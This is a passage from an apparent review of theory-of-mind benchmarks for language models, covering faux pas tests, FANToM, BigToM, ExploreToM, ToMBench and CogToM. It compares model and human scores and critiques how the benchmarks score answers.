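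The researchers gave each of 900 adults one story with one ending, and ran each version fifteen times on every model. They again asked which was more likely, that the speaker knew or did not know. People chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and chose "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. GPT-4's answers shifted in the same two directions, but it was much more likely to say that it could not tell:

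| Ending | Adults unsure | GPT-4 unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 11 of 303 (4%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Neutral | 28 of 303 (9%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| Knowledge implied | 0 of 298 (0%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

GPT-3.5 also responded to the endings but never said it was unsure, even after the neutral remark. LLaMA2 was no more likely to answer "knew" when the remark implied knowledge than when it was neutral. It also said for every story, including those with neutral endings, that someone had said something inappropriate. Its near-perfect score on the original faux pas test, higher than the human score, therefore probably came from a general tendency to assume ignorance.

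This experiment is stronger evidence than the reworded question, because giving the same answer every time could not produce GPT-4's pattern of responses. It shows that GPT-4 used what the speaker said to judge what the speaker knew. The reason for its caution is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop GPT models making unsupported claims also made them reluctant to commit to an answer, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that training for comparison. A reviewer objected that such caution should also have hurt GPT-4 on hints, which likewise require going beyond the text. The researchers replied that a hint invites an open-ended interpretation, whereas the faux pas question requires a definite conclusion. This is plausible, but they did not test it by asking about hints and faux pas in the same format.

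### Asking for the single most likely answer

Holl-Etten and colleagues gave the faux pas test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023, in English and German. In a pilot, the models had given rambling answers with several possibilities, so the researchers told them to choose the single most likely answer, keep it short and take the characters' perspective. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, close to the neurotypical average of 95%.

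This seems to contradict the 60% that Strachan's group found. Holl-Etten and colleagues suggest that their instructions, their questions or a newer version of GPT-4 might explain the difference, but the scoring alone could also explain it. They awarded a point for each of six questions per story, only one of them about what the speaker knew or remembered. If GPT-4 answered that question correctly 60% of the time and the other five every time, it would score 93%. On two of the nine stories in the analysis, it earned exactly 50 of 60 points over ten runs in both languages, the score it would get by failing the same question each time. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that the new instructions overcame GPT-4's reluctance to commit.

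Even with these instructions, 42% of GPT-4's answers in German contained a word such as "maybe". Holl-Etten and colleagues see this as a drawback for a tool meant to help autistic people, who benefit from clear answers. But a tool that confidently explained every ambiguous remark would sometimes mislead them.

They used two other clinical tests. The Social Stories Questionnaire asks which line of a conversation, if any, might upset someone. GPT-4 found 63% of the upsetting remarks in English and 67% in German. In an earlier study, neurotypical women found 70%, neurotypical men 60% and men with Asperger syndrome 50%. GPT-3.5 found less than 30% in either language. The test gives points only for correctly identifying upsetting remarks, so a model isn't penalized for flagging harmless ones, as LLaMA2 tended to do in Strachan's experiment.

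The Story Comprehension Test is similar to the Strange Stories. GPT-4 scored 89% in German but 64% in English, the same as neurotypical adults. Contamination cannot easily explain the higher German score, because the test first appeared in English. The test has only seven stories, so a few odd answers can change the score a lot. For example, in English, GPT-3.5 got full marks on a story about irony, while GPT-4 got half.

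Tests of emotion seem to have been harder. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Attanasio and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored 100% on an Italian test based on the Strange Stories but only 65% on a test that asks what a character feels.

### Models from 2025

The evidence on newer models is narrower. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* covers the Strange Stories, but not hints, irony or faux pas separately. Recent models make few errors on the Strange Stories. Claude did equally well overall with step-by-step reasoning on or off, so the stories no longer require the kind of help Moghaddam and Honey gave GPT-4.

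Researchers have also had a model score clinical tests rather than take them. In *Large language models for autism* (2025), GPT-4o scored 21 participants' answers to theory-of-mind tasks, and four human experts scored the same answers for comparison. Scoring requires a different ability from answering, since the scorer has the rules and only has to judge whether someone else's answer fits them.

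## Clever Hans, FANToM and ExploreToM: benchmarks built to expose shortcuts

Other researchers soon built the kind of benchmark that Ullman had decided against. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) altered Kosinski's forty stories in similar ways and gave them to fifteen models, along with five other tests.

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. He was reacting to small movements his questioners made unknowingly, which a psychologist showed by removing these cues while keeping the sums. For a language model, the equivalent cue would be something in the text, such as the familiar plot of a Sally-Anne story. Several benchmarks since 2023 have tried to remove such cues from their stories while still testing theory of mind.

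### Six tests that did not agree

Shapira's group compared every model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the data set. Two of the tests were SocialIQa and ToMi. The others covered what moving shapes feel or intend (Triangle COPA), what follows from sentences about knowing and thinking, what people in the altered stories believe, and whether someone has committed a faux pas.

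| Test | Best model | GPT-4 | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | 96% | 94% | 52% |
| SocialIQa | 86% | 79% | 36% |
| ToMi | 81% | 70% | 56% |
| Knowing and thinking | 63% | 43% | 63% |
| Original and altered false-belief stories* | 61% | 57% | 25% |
| Faux pas* | 27% | 27% | 30% |

*Share of stories on which every answer was correct.

One premise in the test of knowing and thinking is that John thinks Ann knows there is milk in the kitchen. It follows that John thinks there is milk there, but not that Ann thinks so. GPT-4 scored lower on this test than a program that answers without reading the items. Three models scored 63%, probably by giving the same answer every time.

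A model's score on one test was a poor guide to its scores on the others. Flan-T5-XXL had the best scores on Triangle COPA and SocialIQa but solved only 17% of the false-belief stories, fewer than the baseline. Davinci-003 solved the most false-belief stories but scored only 60% on SocialIQa. A person's success on one theory-of-mind task gives some indication of how they will do on others, but these results suggest that we can't safely assume the same of models.

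Success did not carry over even between two versions of the same task. The researchers rewrote thirty ToMi stories as unfinished sentences, the format Kosinski had used. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's moved-object stories, but on the ToMi stories it scored 52% without second-order questions and 20% with them. The two ToMi scores cannot be plain averages over questions, because at most three of each story's six questions are second-order, and including them could not lower an average of 52% below 26%. The scores presumably count a story only if every answer is right, in which case 52% is compatible with about 85% accuracy per answer. Some of the drop from 87% may therefore come from stricter scoring.

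The altered stories give clearer evidence of a shortcut. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was *on* something instead of inside it. Davinci-002, an older model, scored 67% and 71% on those two alterations, respectively. A model can get both right by always naming the object's real location, so these scores don't show that davinci-002 understood the altered stories better. The adults in Strachan's study also struggled with both alterations. On the fairer question about the character who moved the object, GPT-4 scored 69% and davinci-002 scored 94%.

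Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, but many adults would also fail that standard. More usefully, they propose dividing a data set by type of question and judging a model by its lowest score on any type, so that success on easy questions doesn't offset failure on hard ones.

### BigToM: changing one link at a time

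Models may fail some altered stories for reasons that have little to do with reasoning about minds. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes about transparent containers when the story added that the character could see through them. Pi's group had tried adding a similar sentence, that *anyone* could see inside, and it made no difference. Gandhi's group left such physical puzzles out of their benchmark, BigToM, in which the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story differ only in what the character perceives.

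Every BigToM story follows the same causal template, in which a character's perceptions lead to a belief, and the belief and a desire together lead to an action. In one story, Noor, a barista, wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it, so she believes the pitcher contains oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. If Noor sees the swap, she now believes the pitcher contains almond milk; otherwise, she still believes it contains oat milk. Another control replaces the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play.

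The template supports three kinds of inference:

- **Forward belief:** the story reveals whether Noor saw the swap, and the question is what she believes.
- **Forward action:** the story reveals whether she saw it, and the question is what she will do. The test-taker has to work out her belief on the way.
- **Backward belief:** the story reveals what she does next but not what she saw, and the question is what she believes.

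Forward belief inference requires only P(belief | percept). Forward action inference requires summing P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept) over the possible beliefs. Backward belief inference starts with an action and infers the beliefs that would make it likely. For example, Mei is a pearl diver who has spotted a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster, so she presumably still believes that it contains a pearl.

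GPT-4 wrote the sentences for 200 templates, and the researchers combined them into 25 conditions, making 5,000 items. They counted a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also answered the matching true-belief version correctly. By this standard, GPT-4 with no worked examples scored 97% on forward belief, 79% on forward action and 40% on backward belief. Many of the other models were misled when the story stated Noor's first belief, and tended to repeat it even after she had seen the swap.

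People also found backward belief hard, answering 82% of true-belief versions and 72% of false-belief ones correctly. The answer is never certain, because someone may dive for an oyster without having seen what happened to it, or for some other reason. Backward belief was the only one of the three inferences on which GPT-4 did clearly worse than people.

To check whether using GPT-4 to write a test for GPT-4 was circular, the researchers had Claude 2 write a second set. GPT-4 scored about the same on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. A model can fail a test it wrote, because it can write the pieces of a story in order without being able to reconstruct a missing one.

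The forward-belief questions no longer separate good models. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 400 of them and reports scores of 99% for GPT-5.4, 98.75% for Gemini 3 Flash and 93.25% for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on these questions in 2023. The 2026 comparison leaves out backward-belief questions, so its near-perfect scores are no evidence of progress on those.

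### A conversation with someone missing

BigToM's stories state whether the character noticed the crucial event, which makes the question about the character's belief easier. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (*FANToM*, 2023) argued that written stories in general reveal too much about what characters know, for example by stating that Carlos did not see the apple being moved and so does not know where it is. People in real conversations rarely announce what they don't know. FANToM therefore uses 256 conversations that people join and leave, written by davinci-003 and checked by crowd workers.

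In one of them, Kailey leaves to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally carry on talking. Linda tells the others about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, but nobody repeats the breed. The model reads the whole exchange, so it knows something that Kailey does not. The benchmark then asks about this one fact in six ways:

| Question type | Example | Correct answer |
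|---|---|---|
| Belief, free response | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know |
| Belief, two options | The same question | She does not know |
| Who can answer, as a list | Who knows the answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the answer? | Yes |
| Who has the information, as a list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
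| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The wrong option for the belief question, that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever, shares more words with the conversation than the right one does. A model that picks the option most similar to the text will get the question wrong. All six question types depend on working out who was present when Linda mentioned the breed, so Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it answers only some of them correctly.

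On FANToM's strictest measure, a set of questions counts as correct only if every answer is right. People got 87.5% of sets right. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 26.6%, ChatGPT 3.7% and Llama 2 0.4%. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, reached 53.7% after fine-tuning on other FANToM conversations, and it was about as good as people on individual question types. When the researchers repeated the test in October 2023 with the same version of GPT-4 they had used in June, its score fell to 14.8%.

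The gap between people and GPT-4 is real, but the all-or-nothing rule exaggerates it, as it did in Kosinski's test. The score used to compare them requires about twelve correct answers per set. On average, a set has two belief questions, nearly four yes-or-no questions of each kind, and two list questions. There are several yes-or-no questions because they cover every character. Free-response questions do not count towards this score. If errors were independent, GPT-4's 26.6% would correspond to about 90% accuracy per answer. The human volunteers, who were computer science graduate students, answered only the two-option and list questions. They got 28 of 32 sets right, or 87.5%.

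Kim's group did not ask people the yes-or-no questions because they seemed redundant. Someone who has just listed Linda, David and Sally will not then deny that Sally knows. Models do contradict themselves in this way, and GPT-4 gave consistent answers about a character at most 73% of the time. The models also did better on the two-option belief question than on listing who knew the fact, although anyone who understood why Kailey didn't know it should have been able to make the list. Their most common mistake in the lists was including people who had been out of the room.

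Later results depend heavily on which score researchers report. On the all-questions score, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* gives 11.1% for GPT-4o, 37.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 44.4% for o1-preview, but only 1.9% for o3-mini, even at its highest reasoning setting. Lengthy reasoning alone is therefore not enough. This fits the observation in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models behave differently on social problems than in other domains.

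Lei and colleagues report much higher scores, 88% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash, but these are averages over 324 belief questions. A model can score 88% on those and still fail most complete sets. GPT-4 scored about 65% on FANToM's belief questions in 2023, so models have clearly improved on them, but these averages don't show whether models have also become consistent.

### Stories chosen because models fail them

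A fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve and its items leak into training data. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that generates new stories and keeps the ones a particular model gets wrong.

The program builds stories from a small set of actions. People can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change an object's state, tell someone about a change, or chat about a topic, in private or to everyone present. Each action has conditions (Charles cannot enter the kitchen if he is already there) and effects on the world and people's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the room, Anne knows that the apple is salted and Beth knows that Anne knows. The program can also add a hidden witness, or make someone in the room too distracted to notice. Beth would then be wrong about what other people know,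 which ToMi's rules did not allow.

The program updates every character's beliefs after each action, so it can produce the answer key without a language model. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and agreed with the key on 99. A language model can then rewrite the list of actions as a natural-sounding story, but agreement drops to 89% for these stories, so the researchers used only the lists for testing.

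ExploreToM searches for hard stories with A*, a standard search method that keeps extending the most promising option so far. It ranks each unfinished story *s* by *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), where lower values are better. The first term, *g*(*s*), is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly. The second, *h*(*s*), is a penalty of at most 0.1 for stories that seem unlikely to meet set requirements, such as the number of people. The program estimates this penalty by trying fifty random continuations. It adds three actions at a time and tests up to fifty unfinished stories in each search.

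ExploreToM's best-known results are accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are each model's lowest of eighteen scores, one for each combination of actions allowed in the stories. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories in which people come and go while objects move between containers and rooms. Llama scored 0% on stories in which objects move between containers, with hidden witnesses and distracted characters. GPT-4o's highest score was 77%, on stories about private conversations, and its average was about 38%.

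Even the average understates the model's ability, because the search kept stories on which the model had already failed. Suppose each story has ten questions, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly and makes its errors at random. It will get at least three questions wrong on about 7% of stories, so a search through fifty stories should find three or four that make the model look much worse than it is. A model's score on selected stories is therefore a lower bound on its score on randomly chosen stories of the same kind.

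Trying each model's stories on the other models gives some idea of how much the selection matters. These scores include second-order questions:

| Stories selected to defeat | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-4o did 7 to 13 points better on stories chosen to defeat another model than on stories chosen to defeat it. But scores of 68% and 74% are still low for short stories with an unambiguous answer, so chance explains only part of the difficulty. Both models also did far better here than on the first-order questions alone, probably because the search used only first-order questions to select the stories, not because second-order beliefs are easier. The search method mattered less, since generating many stories at random and keeping the hardest produced a set only 2 points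 easier.

Sclar and colleagues also used the program to make training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions and tested it on older benchmarks. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a set of similar stories with questions up to the fourth order. It gained 6 points on BigToM and nothing on FANToM, where it stayed below 1%. The researchers attribute the FANToM result to the length of its texts, since they had trained the model only on short ones. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model improved most on stories made of the same actions as its training data.

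Models that have not trained on such stories still do poorly on a fixed set of 1,066 ExploreToM questions. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 67% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek-V3. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 61% without special training, slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter version. It seems unlikely that so small a model can follow hidden witnesses almost as well as GPT-4o. Lu's group noticed that the yes-or-no answers in ExploreToM were heavily unbalanced and left those questions out of their training data. The imbalance may give models a shortcut, even though the benchmark was designed to expose shortcuts.

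### Belief reasoning or bookkeeping

ExploreToM calls a question "interesting" if different characters would answer it differently. If everyone in the story knows where Anne is, a question about where Charles thinks she is can be answered by keeping track of Anne alone. Models did worse on these supposedly easier questions. GPT-4o got 37% of them right, compared with 58% of the interesting ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Much of their trouble was apparently with state tracking (keeping an accurate record of a changing world) rather than with differences between people's beliefs.

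Passes on these benchmarks are also open to question, since a model might do well by learning the bookkeeping. Lu's group trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions based on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Some were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching the right answer after writing out their reasoning. Others were trained directly on the correct answers, with no reasoning included.

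The second method worked at least as well, bringing the 7-billion-parameter model to 87% on Hi-ToM. With reinforcement learning, the larger models produced careful accounts of who knew what, but the smaller ones nearly stopped producing explanations. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 88% shorter, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%.

Lu and colleagues infer that models can solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states. That is true of the written reasoning, but a network might still track beliefs internally, just as adults can say where Sally will look without explaining why. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) provides stronger evidence that models use shortcuts. Before training, a small model answered 66% of Hi-ToM's first-order questions and 34% of its fourth-order questions correctly. After training on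 lower orders only, it answered 73% of the first-order questions and 94% of the fourth-order questions correctly. Following four nested beliefs should be harder than following one, so a model that does better on the fourth-order questions has more likely learned a regularity in how Hi-ToM builds its stories than learned to track beliefs.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each story into a formal planning language with seven actions, such as move, open and tell. An ordinary program then carried out the actions, rejected any that were impossible, and recorded the state of the world after each one. The model answered the question from this record. With this method, GPT-4o's average on FANToM rose from 45% to about 80%. It reached 88% on a benchmark of household actions and 89% on one of interactions between several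 people. They conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they parse stories and track state unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

On FANToM, parsing seems to matter more than state tracking, since GPT-4o scored about 75% from the translated actions alone. The remaining gap to human performance is also wider than the paper suggests. It compares 80% with a human score of 87.5% as if both were averages per question, but in the FANToM paper 87.5% is the share of complete sets that people got right, so their average per question must have been higher.

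A deeper problem with calling all of this state tracking is that the program also records who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. In FANToM, knowing who heard Linda mention the golden retriever is nearly all a model needs to answer the question. The separate memories that Grant's group gave each character raised the same problem. When a test is about who knows what, there may be no principled way to decide whether the program has taken over the bookkeeping or the theory of mind.

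Lei and colleagues' method roughly separates working out perspectives from keeping track of the world's state. For a question about what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks, it reconstructs the story as Elizabeth experienced it, then reconstructs Isabella's experience from within Elizabeth's version. The model then only has to say where the object is in the final version. GPT-5.4 scored 78% on Hi-ToM with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (60% on second-order questions) and 100% with this method. It scored 93% with the nested perspectives but no explicit record of the world's state, so most of its gain came from working out perspectives. For Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5, keeping a record of the state helped more.

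Evidence from inside a model favours a general mechanism. Sahin and colleagues also compared false beliefs with Python code. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so *b* keeps its old contents when the program changes *a*, much as Sally keeps her old belief. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so *b* changes too. The components of Qwen2.5-14B that responded to this difference were largely the same ones that responded to the difference between false and true beliefs. Shifting their activity in a direction calculated from the code examples changed the model's answers about beliefs. The effect was about three-quarters as large as with a direction calculated from belief stories. The stories were simple, with a single change, and nobody has yet tested whether the same components matter for ExploreToM's more complicated plots.

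Yi's group suggest that benchmark builders supply the verified record of events and keep the questions that models still get wrong. They examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors on the two other benchmarks, and in 27 the record was correct but the inference was wrong. In one, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave. She sees chips in the microwave and leaves them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

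## EPITOME, ToMBench and CogToM: large benchmarks made from psychological tests

FANToM and ExploreToM have thousands of questions, but almost all concern who knows or believes what. Psychologists also test whether people understand hints, hidden feelings, white lies and other people's wishes. The adapted tests that Strachan's group and others gave to models cover some of these abilities, but each has only a handful of items. EPITOME, ToMBench and CogToM combine the two approaches. Each includes a range of psychological tests, and the two larger benchmarks have around a hundred newly written stories for most of their tests.

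Such hybrids fit badly into the Leiden group's 2023 division. The 2026 regrouping by Kouwenhoven and colleagues suits them better because it sorts tests by where their material comes from rather than by size. EPITOME, ToMBench and CogToM would all belong with Kosinski's forty stories and the much larger Hi-ToM, while FANToM is in a different group.

### An inventory of children's tests becomes a checklist

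Testing theory of mind broadly requires a list of the abilities it includes. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) sorted about 220 tests from about 830 articles. They grouped the 39 abilities these tests measure into seven categories: beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication. They called this list ATOMS, for Abilities in Theory of Mind Space. Only 25 of the tests covered more than one category.

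*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a 36-ability version of this inventory as a checklist to compare what each benchmark covers. It marks 3 abilities for ToMi, 6 for BigToM, 13 for EPITOME, 31 for ToMBench and all 36 for CogToM.

The ticks are a rough guide at best. One of the abilities is understanding a false belief that arises when something unexpected breaks a predictable sequence. In a ToMBench question with this label, a boy is disappointed to get a bicycle for his birthday, and the correct explanation is that he wanted a computer. The question seems to involve desire and emotion but no false belief. Tong and colleagues interpreted the ability differently and wrote new items that extend the standard false-belief stories, yet both benchmarks get the tick. EPITOME gets no tick for second-order beliefs, although one of its tests is about nested mental states.

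ATOMS describes what psychologists designed their tests to measure. Sorting the tests does not show that children have 39 separate abilities, and it shows even less about how abilities divide in a language model.

### EPITOME: six experiments with their own human data

Jones, Trott and Bergen published EPITOME (Experimental Protocol Inventory for Theory of Mind Evaluation) in 2024. They wanted to know whether patterns in language alone could explain how well people do on theory-of-mind tests, so they gave people and language models the same items. The six experiments are on false beliefs, nested mental states, the Strange Stories, the characters in a Hemingway story, indirect requests, and scalar implicature.

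The last two test whether someone uses a speaker's knowledge to interpret a remark. "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but probably not if the speaker knows the heater is broken. Scalar implicature concerns words such as "some". Suppose Laura receives three letters, and letters to her company nearly always contain checks. If she has opened all three and says that some contain checks, a listener can conclude that at least one doesn't. If she has opened only two, the listener can't conclude this.

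Models matched people on several of the six experiments but made systematic errors on others, mainly where they had to combine what someone knew with what that person said. This weakness is more specific than Strachan's results suggest, since GPT-4 did well on hints and irony. A hint usually means the same thing whatever the speaker knows, so a model can interpret it from familiar phrasing.

The human data also show what counts as a good score. In EPITOME, for example, people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so a model that scores 85% on them does about as well as people.

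### ToMBench and the ten-point gap

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed *ToMBench* to cover a broad range of the ATOMS abilities. They chose eight psychological tests, including the false belief, hinting, Strange Stories and faux pas tests. These covered only 19 of the abilities, so they added questions for another 12. They left out percepts, which they thought required pictures, and some mixed abilities.

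To avoid contamination, the researchers wrote all 2,860 questions themselves, in Chinese, after psychologists had trained them. They took ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Zhihu. A second member of the team answered each question without help, and a third joined the discussion if the first two could not agree. GPT-4 translated the questions into English without seeing the answers, and the team checked the translations.

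The best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3% across the eight tests, compared with 85.4% for people. The size of the gap varies greatly between categories, as these scores for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 show:

| Category | People | GPT-4, Chinese | GPT-4, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Non-literal communication | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Intention | 90% | 78% | 85% |
| Knowledge | 82% | 58% | 52% |

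People's lead over GPT-4 would have been larger if the benchmark had included more questions about knowledge. It would have disappeared if the benchmark had used only false-belief stories, because GPT-4 outscored people on those. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's high scores on these stories to their rigid plots and the many examples in training data.

The knowledge category includes one kind of question that one version of GPT-4 nearly always got wrong. A robot called Tinklo lives on a space station and knows nothing about plants. It sways and bends like flowers in the wind and people smelling flowers. The question is what Tinklo might be imitating, and the answer has to be something it knows about, such as another robot picking things up. People answered 93% of such questions correctly, while two versions of GPT-4 scored 27% and 3% in English. Guessing among the four options would give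 25%, so the weaker version must have been choosing a particular wrong answer. It probably picked whatever the movement looked like to the reader, which is the same kind of mistake as saying that Sally will look in the box.

Chen and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning almost never helped, which is true of the overall averages, but the ten models' average on knowledge questions rose from 34% to 41%.

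The human baseline comes from 20 graduate students who completed the Chinese version "together" for 15 dollars each, so they presumably split up the questions, with each answering about 143. Some abilities have only 20 questions, so the human score for each of these may be based on just 20 answers, one per question. The students' average across all the questions is much more reliable.

On story accuracy, the all-or-nothing measure introduced with ToMi, human scores fell to about 72% and the best model's to about 56%, widening the gap from 10 points to 16.

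### A faux pas story, from interview to multiple choice

Psychologists usually give the original faux pas test as an interview. The experimenter reads out a story, such as the one in which Lisa insults Jill's new curtains, and leaves a printed copy on the table. The adult version in *Toward workforce integration*, a study of autistic young adults, has eight questions per story, two of which require an explanation. *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome* words one of these as "Why do you think they said it?", and a good answer is that Lisa didn't mean to be rude. Half of the twenty stories contain no faux pas.

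The interview questions also depend on earlier answers. In the version that *Examining differences in cognitive and affective theory of mind* describes, anyone who doesn't notice the faux pas skips to the control questions about the story's events, so they can't gain points by guessing at the rest. This procedure takes time. For *Correlational structure of ‘frontal’ tests and intelligence tests indicates two components*, researchers taped people's answers and then marked them against written guidelines.

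ToMBench has a new story on the same pattern. Xiao Ming badly wants to win a composition competition but is away from school when Xiao Hong wins it. On Monday she tells him that his composition was "not bad, just a bit regrettable". CogToM reduces the test further, to a single question per story:

| In the interview | In ToMBench | In CogToM |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say something they shouldn't have? | two options | – |
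| Who said it, or what was it? | four options | four options |
| Why shouldn't they have said it? | – | – |
| Why did they say it? | – | – |
| Did the speaker know? | two options | – |
| How did the other person feel? | – | – |
| What happened in the story? | four options | – |

The main advantage is scale. ToMBench has 560 faux pas questions about 140 stories, and a computer can mark them instantly and consistently. The format also forces a choice. GPT-4 often replied that the story about Lisa's curtains didn't specify the answer, but here it can say only that Xiao Hong knows or doesn't know how much Xiao Ming wanted to win. This stops caution from lowering the score, but also hides it from researchers.

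Multiple-choice tests remove the evidence of why someone gave an answer. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, several people answered the first question by denying that the speaker had said anything wrong, and one explained that "he forgot". Under the original rules, that answer is a mistake and they would get no credit for the story. But the explanation shows that they had understood the speaker, so Strachan's group scored only the last question. A multiple-choice test would have recorded only the "no", which would have given the group no reason to reconsider the scoring.

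Multiple choice also lets models score points by guessing. A model that answered ToMBench's four questions at random would get 37.5% of them right on average, though it would get all four right for only 1.6% of stories. A model with the habits LLaMA2 appeared to have in Strachan's experiment, always reporting a faux pas and assuming the speaker's ignorance, might do much better. If every story contains a faux pas and the model also remembers who won the competition, it will score 75% without working out which remark was hurtful. CogToM's single question has the opposite weakness, because a model can answer it by choosing the rudest sentence, without considering what the speaker knew.

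In one ToMBench item about hints, a man tastes his wife's cooking and asks whether it has been a long time since they bought salt. The model must choose what he "really" wants to say, and one option is that the food needs salt. Because the word "really" signals a hidden meaning and the options include it, the item cannot show whether a model would notice the hint unprompted. In this respect it resembles the direct questions that raised ChatGPT's hinting scores in Brunet-Gouet's study.

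### CogToM: 46 kinds of test

Tong and colleagues published CogToM in January 2026. It has 8,513 questions of 46 kinds in Chinese and English. The team wrote five to ten examples of each kind, and GPT-5.1 produced more. Team members screened these, and then 42 graduate students, working in pairs, answered the questions without seeing their partners' answers. A team member settled disagreements and corrected or discarded faulty items. In all, 49 people took part.

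Some of CogToM's new stories are not original. Two of its examples are almost identical to examples in the ToMBench paper. One is a persuasion task about a girl who wants to go to an amusement park, and the other is about a painting thrown away at a school exhibition. Models trained since 2024 may have had these stories in their training data.

The researchers tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The earliest, such as Llama 2, scored about 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. The models averaged 90–100% accuracy on most questions of the kinds found in earlier benchmarks. The difficult questions mostly came from tests that earlier benchmarks had left out.

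CogToM has no human scores to set beside these. To estimate how hard each test is for people, Tong and colleagues instead used the share of questions on which the two students in a pair agreed:

| What the test requires | Models' average accuracy | Students' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of someone's several wishes | about 95% | 100% |
| Writing for readers who know different amounts | over 70% | 86% |
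| Giving someone the food *they* like | about 60% | 100% |
| Predicting the mistake of someone who lacks one sense | about 50% | 71% |
| Working out what someone opposite can see | below 30% | 94% |

Agreement is a better measure of clarity than of difficulty, because the students had studied instructions and examples for each test, and two people can agree on a question that most others would find hard. But the column still helps readers decide which low scores to take seriously. Before the final corrections, 28% of the questions about a missing sense had some defect, a problem the food questions did not have. Models' poor results on the missing-sense questions may therefore partly reflect unclear questions.

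In one of those, Ayaka tastes carrots, broccoli and cookies, and likes only the broccoli. The model is told that "you" love cookies and dislike broccoli, and is asked what you should give Ayaka when she asks for more. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early small model, was right only 5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually have chosen one particular wrong food, most likely the cookies. In the 1997 experiment behind this question, 14-month-olds made a similar mistake, offering an adult the food they liked themselves, while 18-month-olds offered the food the adult liked.

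Qwen-7B-Chat did much better on questions about hidden emotions, which children master years later, scoring 71%. GPT-5.1 shows a milder form of this reversal, scoring 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on the "see-know" test, which asks what someone knows or will do given what they have seen. Tong and colleagues connect this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for small children are often hard for machines, and vice versa. They suggest that models learn about emotions from the huge amount of text about the subject but lack experience of seeing and handling things.

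That may be right, but the children's timetable comes from tests with real food and objects, while the models answered written questions with four answer choices. Turning a toddler's test into text can make it harder, and turning an adult's interview into multiple choice can make it easier. The see-know result is more convincing than the food result because it came from a frontier model and fits the trouble earlier models had on FANToM working out who had heard what.

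### What someone else can see

Scores in CogToM are lowest on perspective items, where the median accuracy was about 20%, again below chance. In one item, a die has a picture on each face, numbered from one to six, and the numbers on opposite faces add up to seven. You see the sun, which is number one, so a person standing opposite sees the snowflake, which is number six. In other items, four objects sit at the corners of a table, and the model has to work out how they look from the left, the right or the far side.

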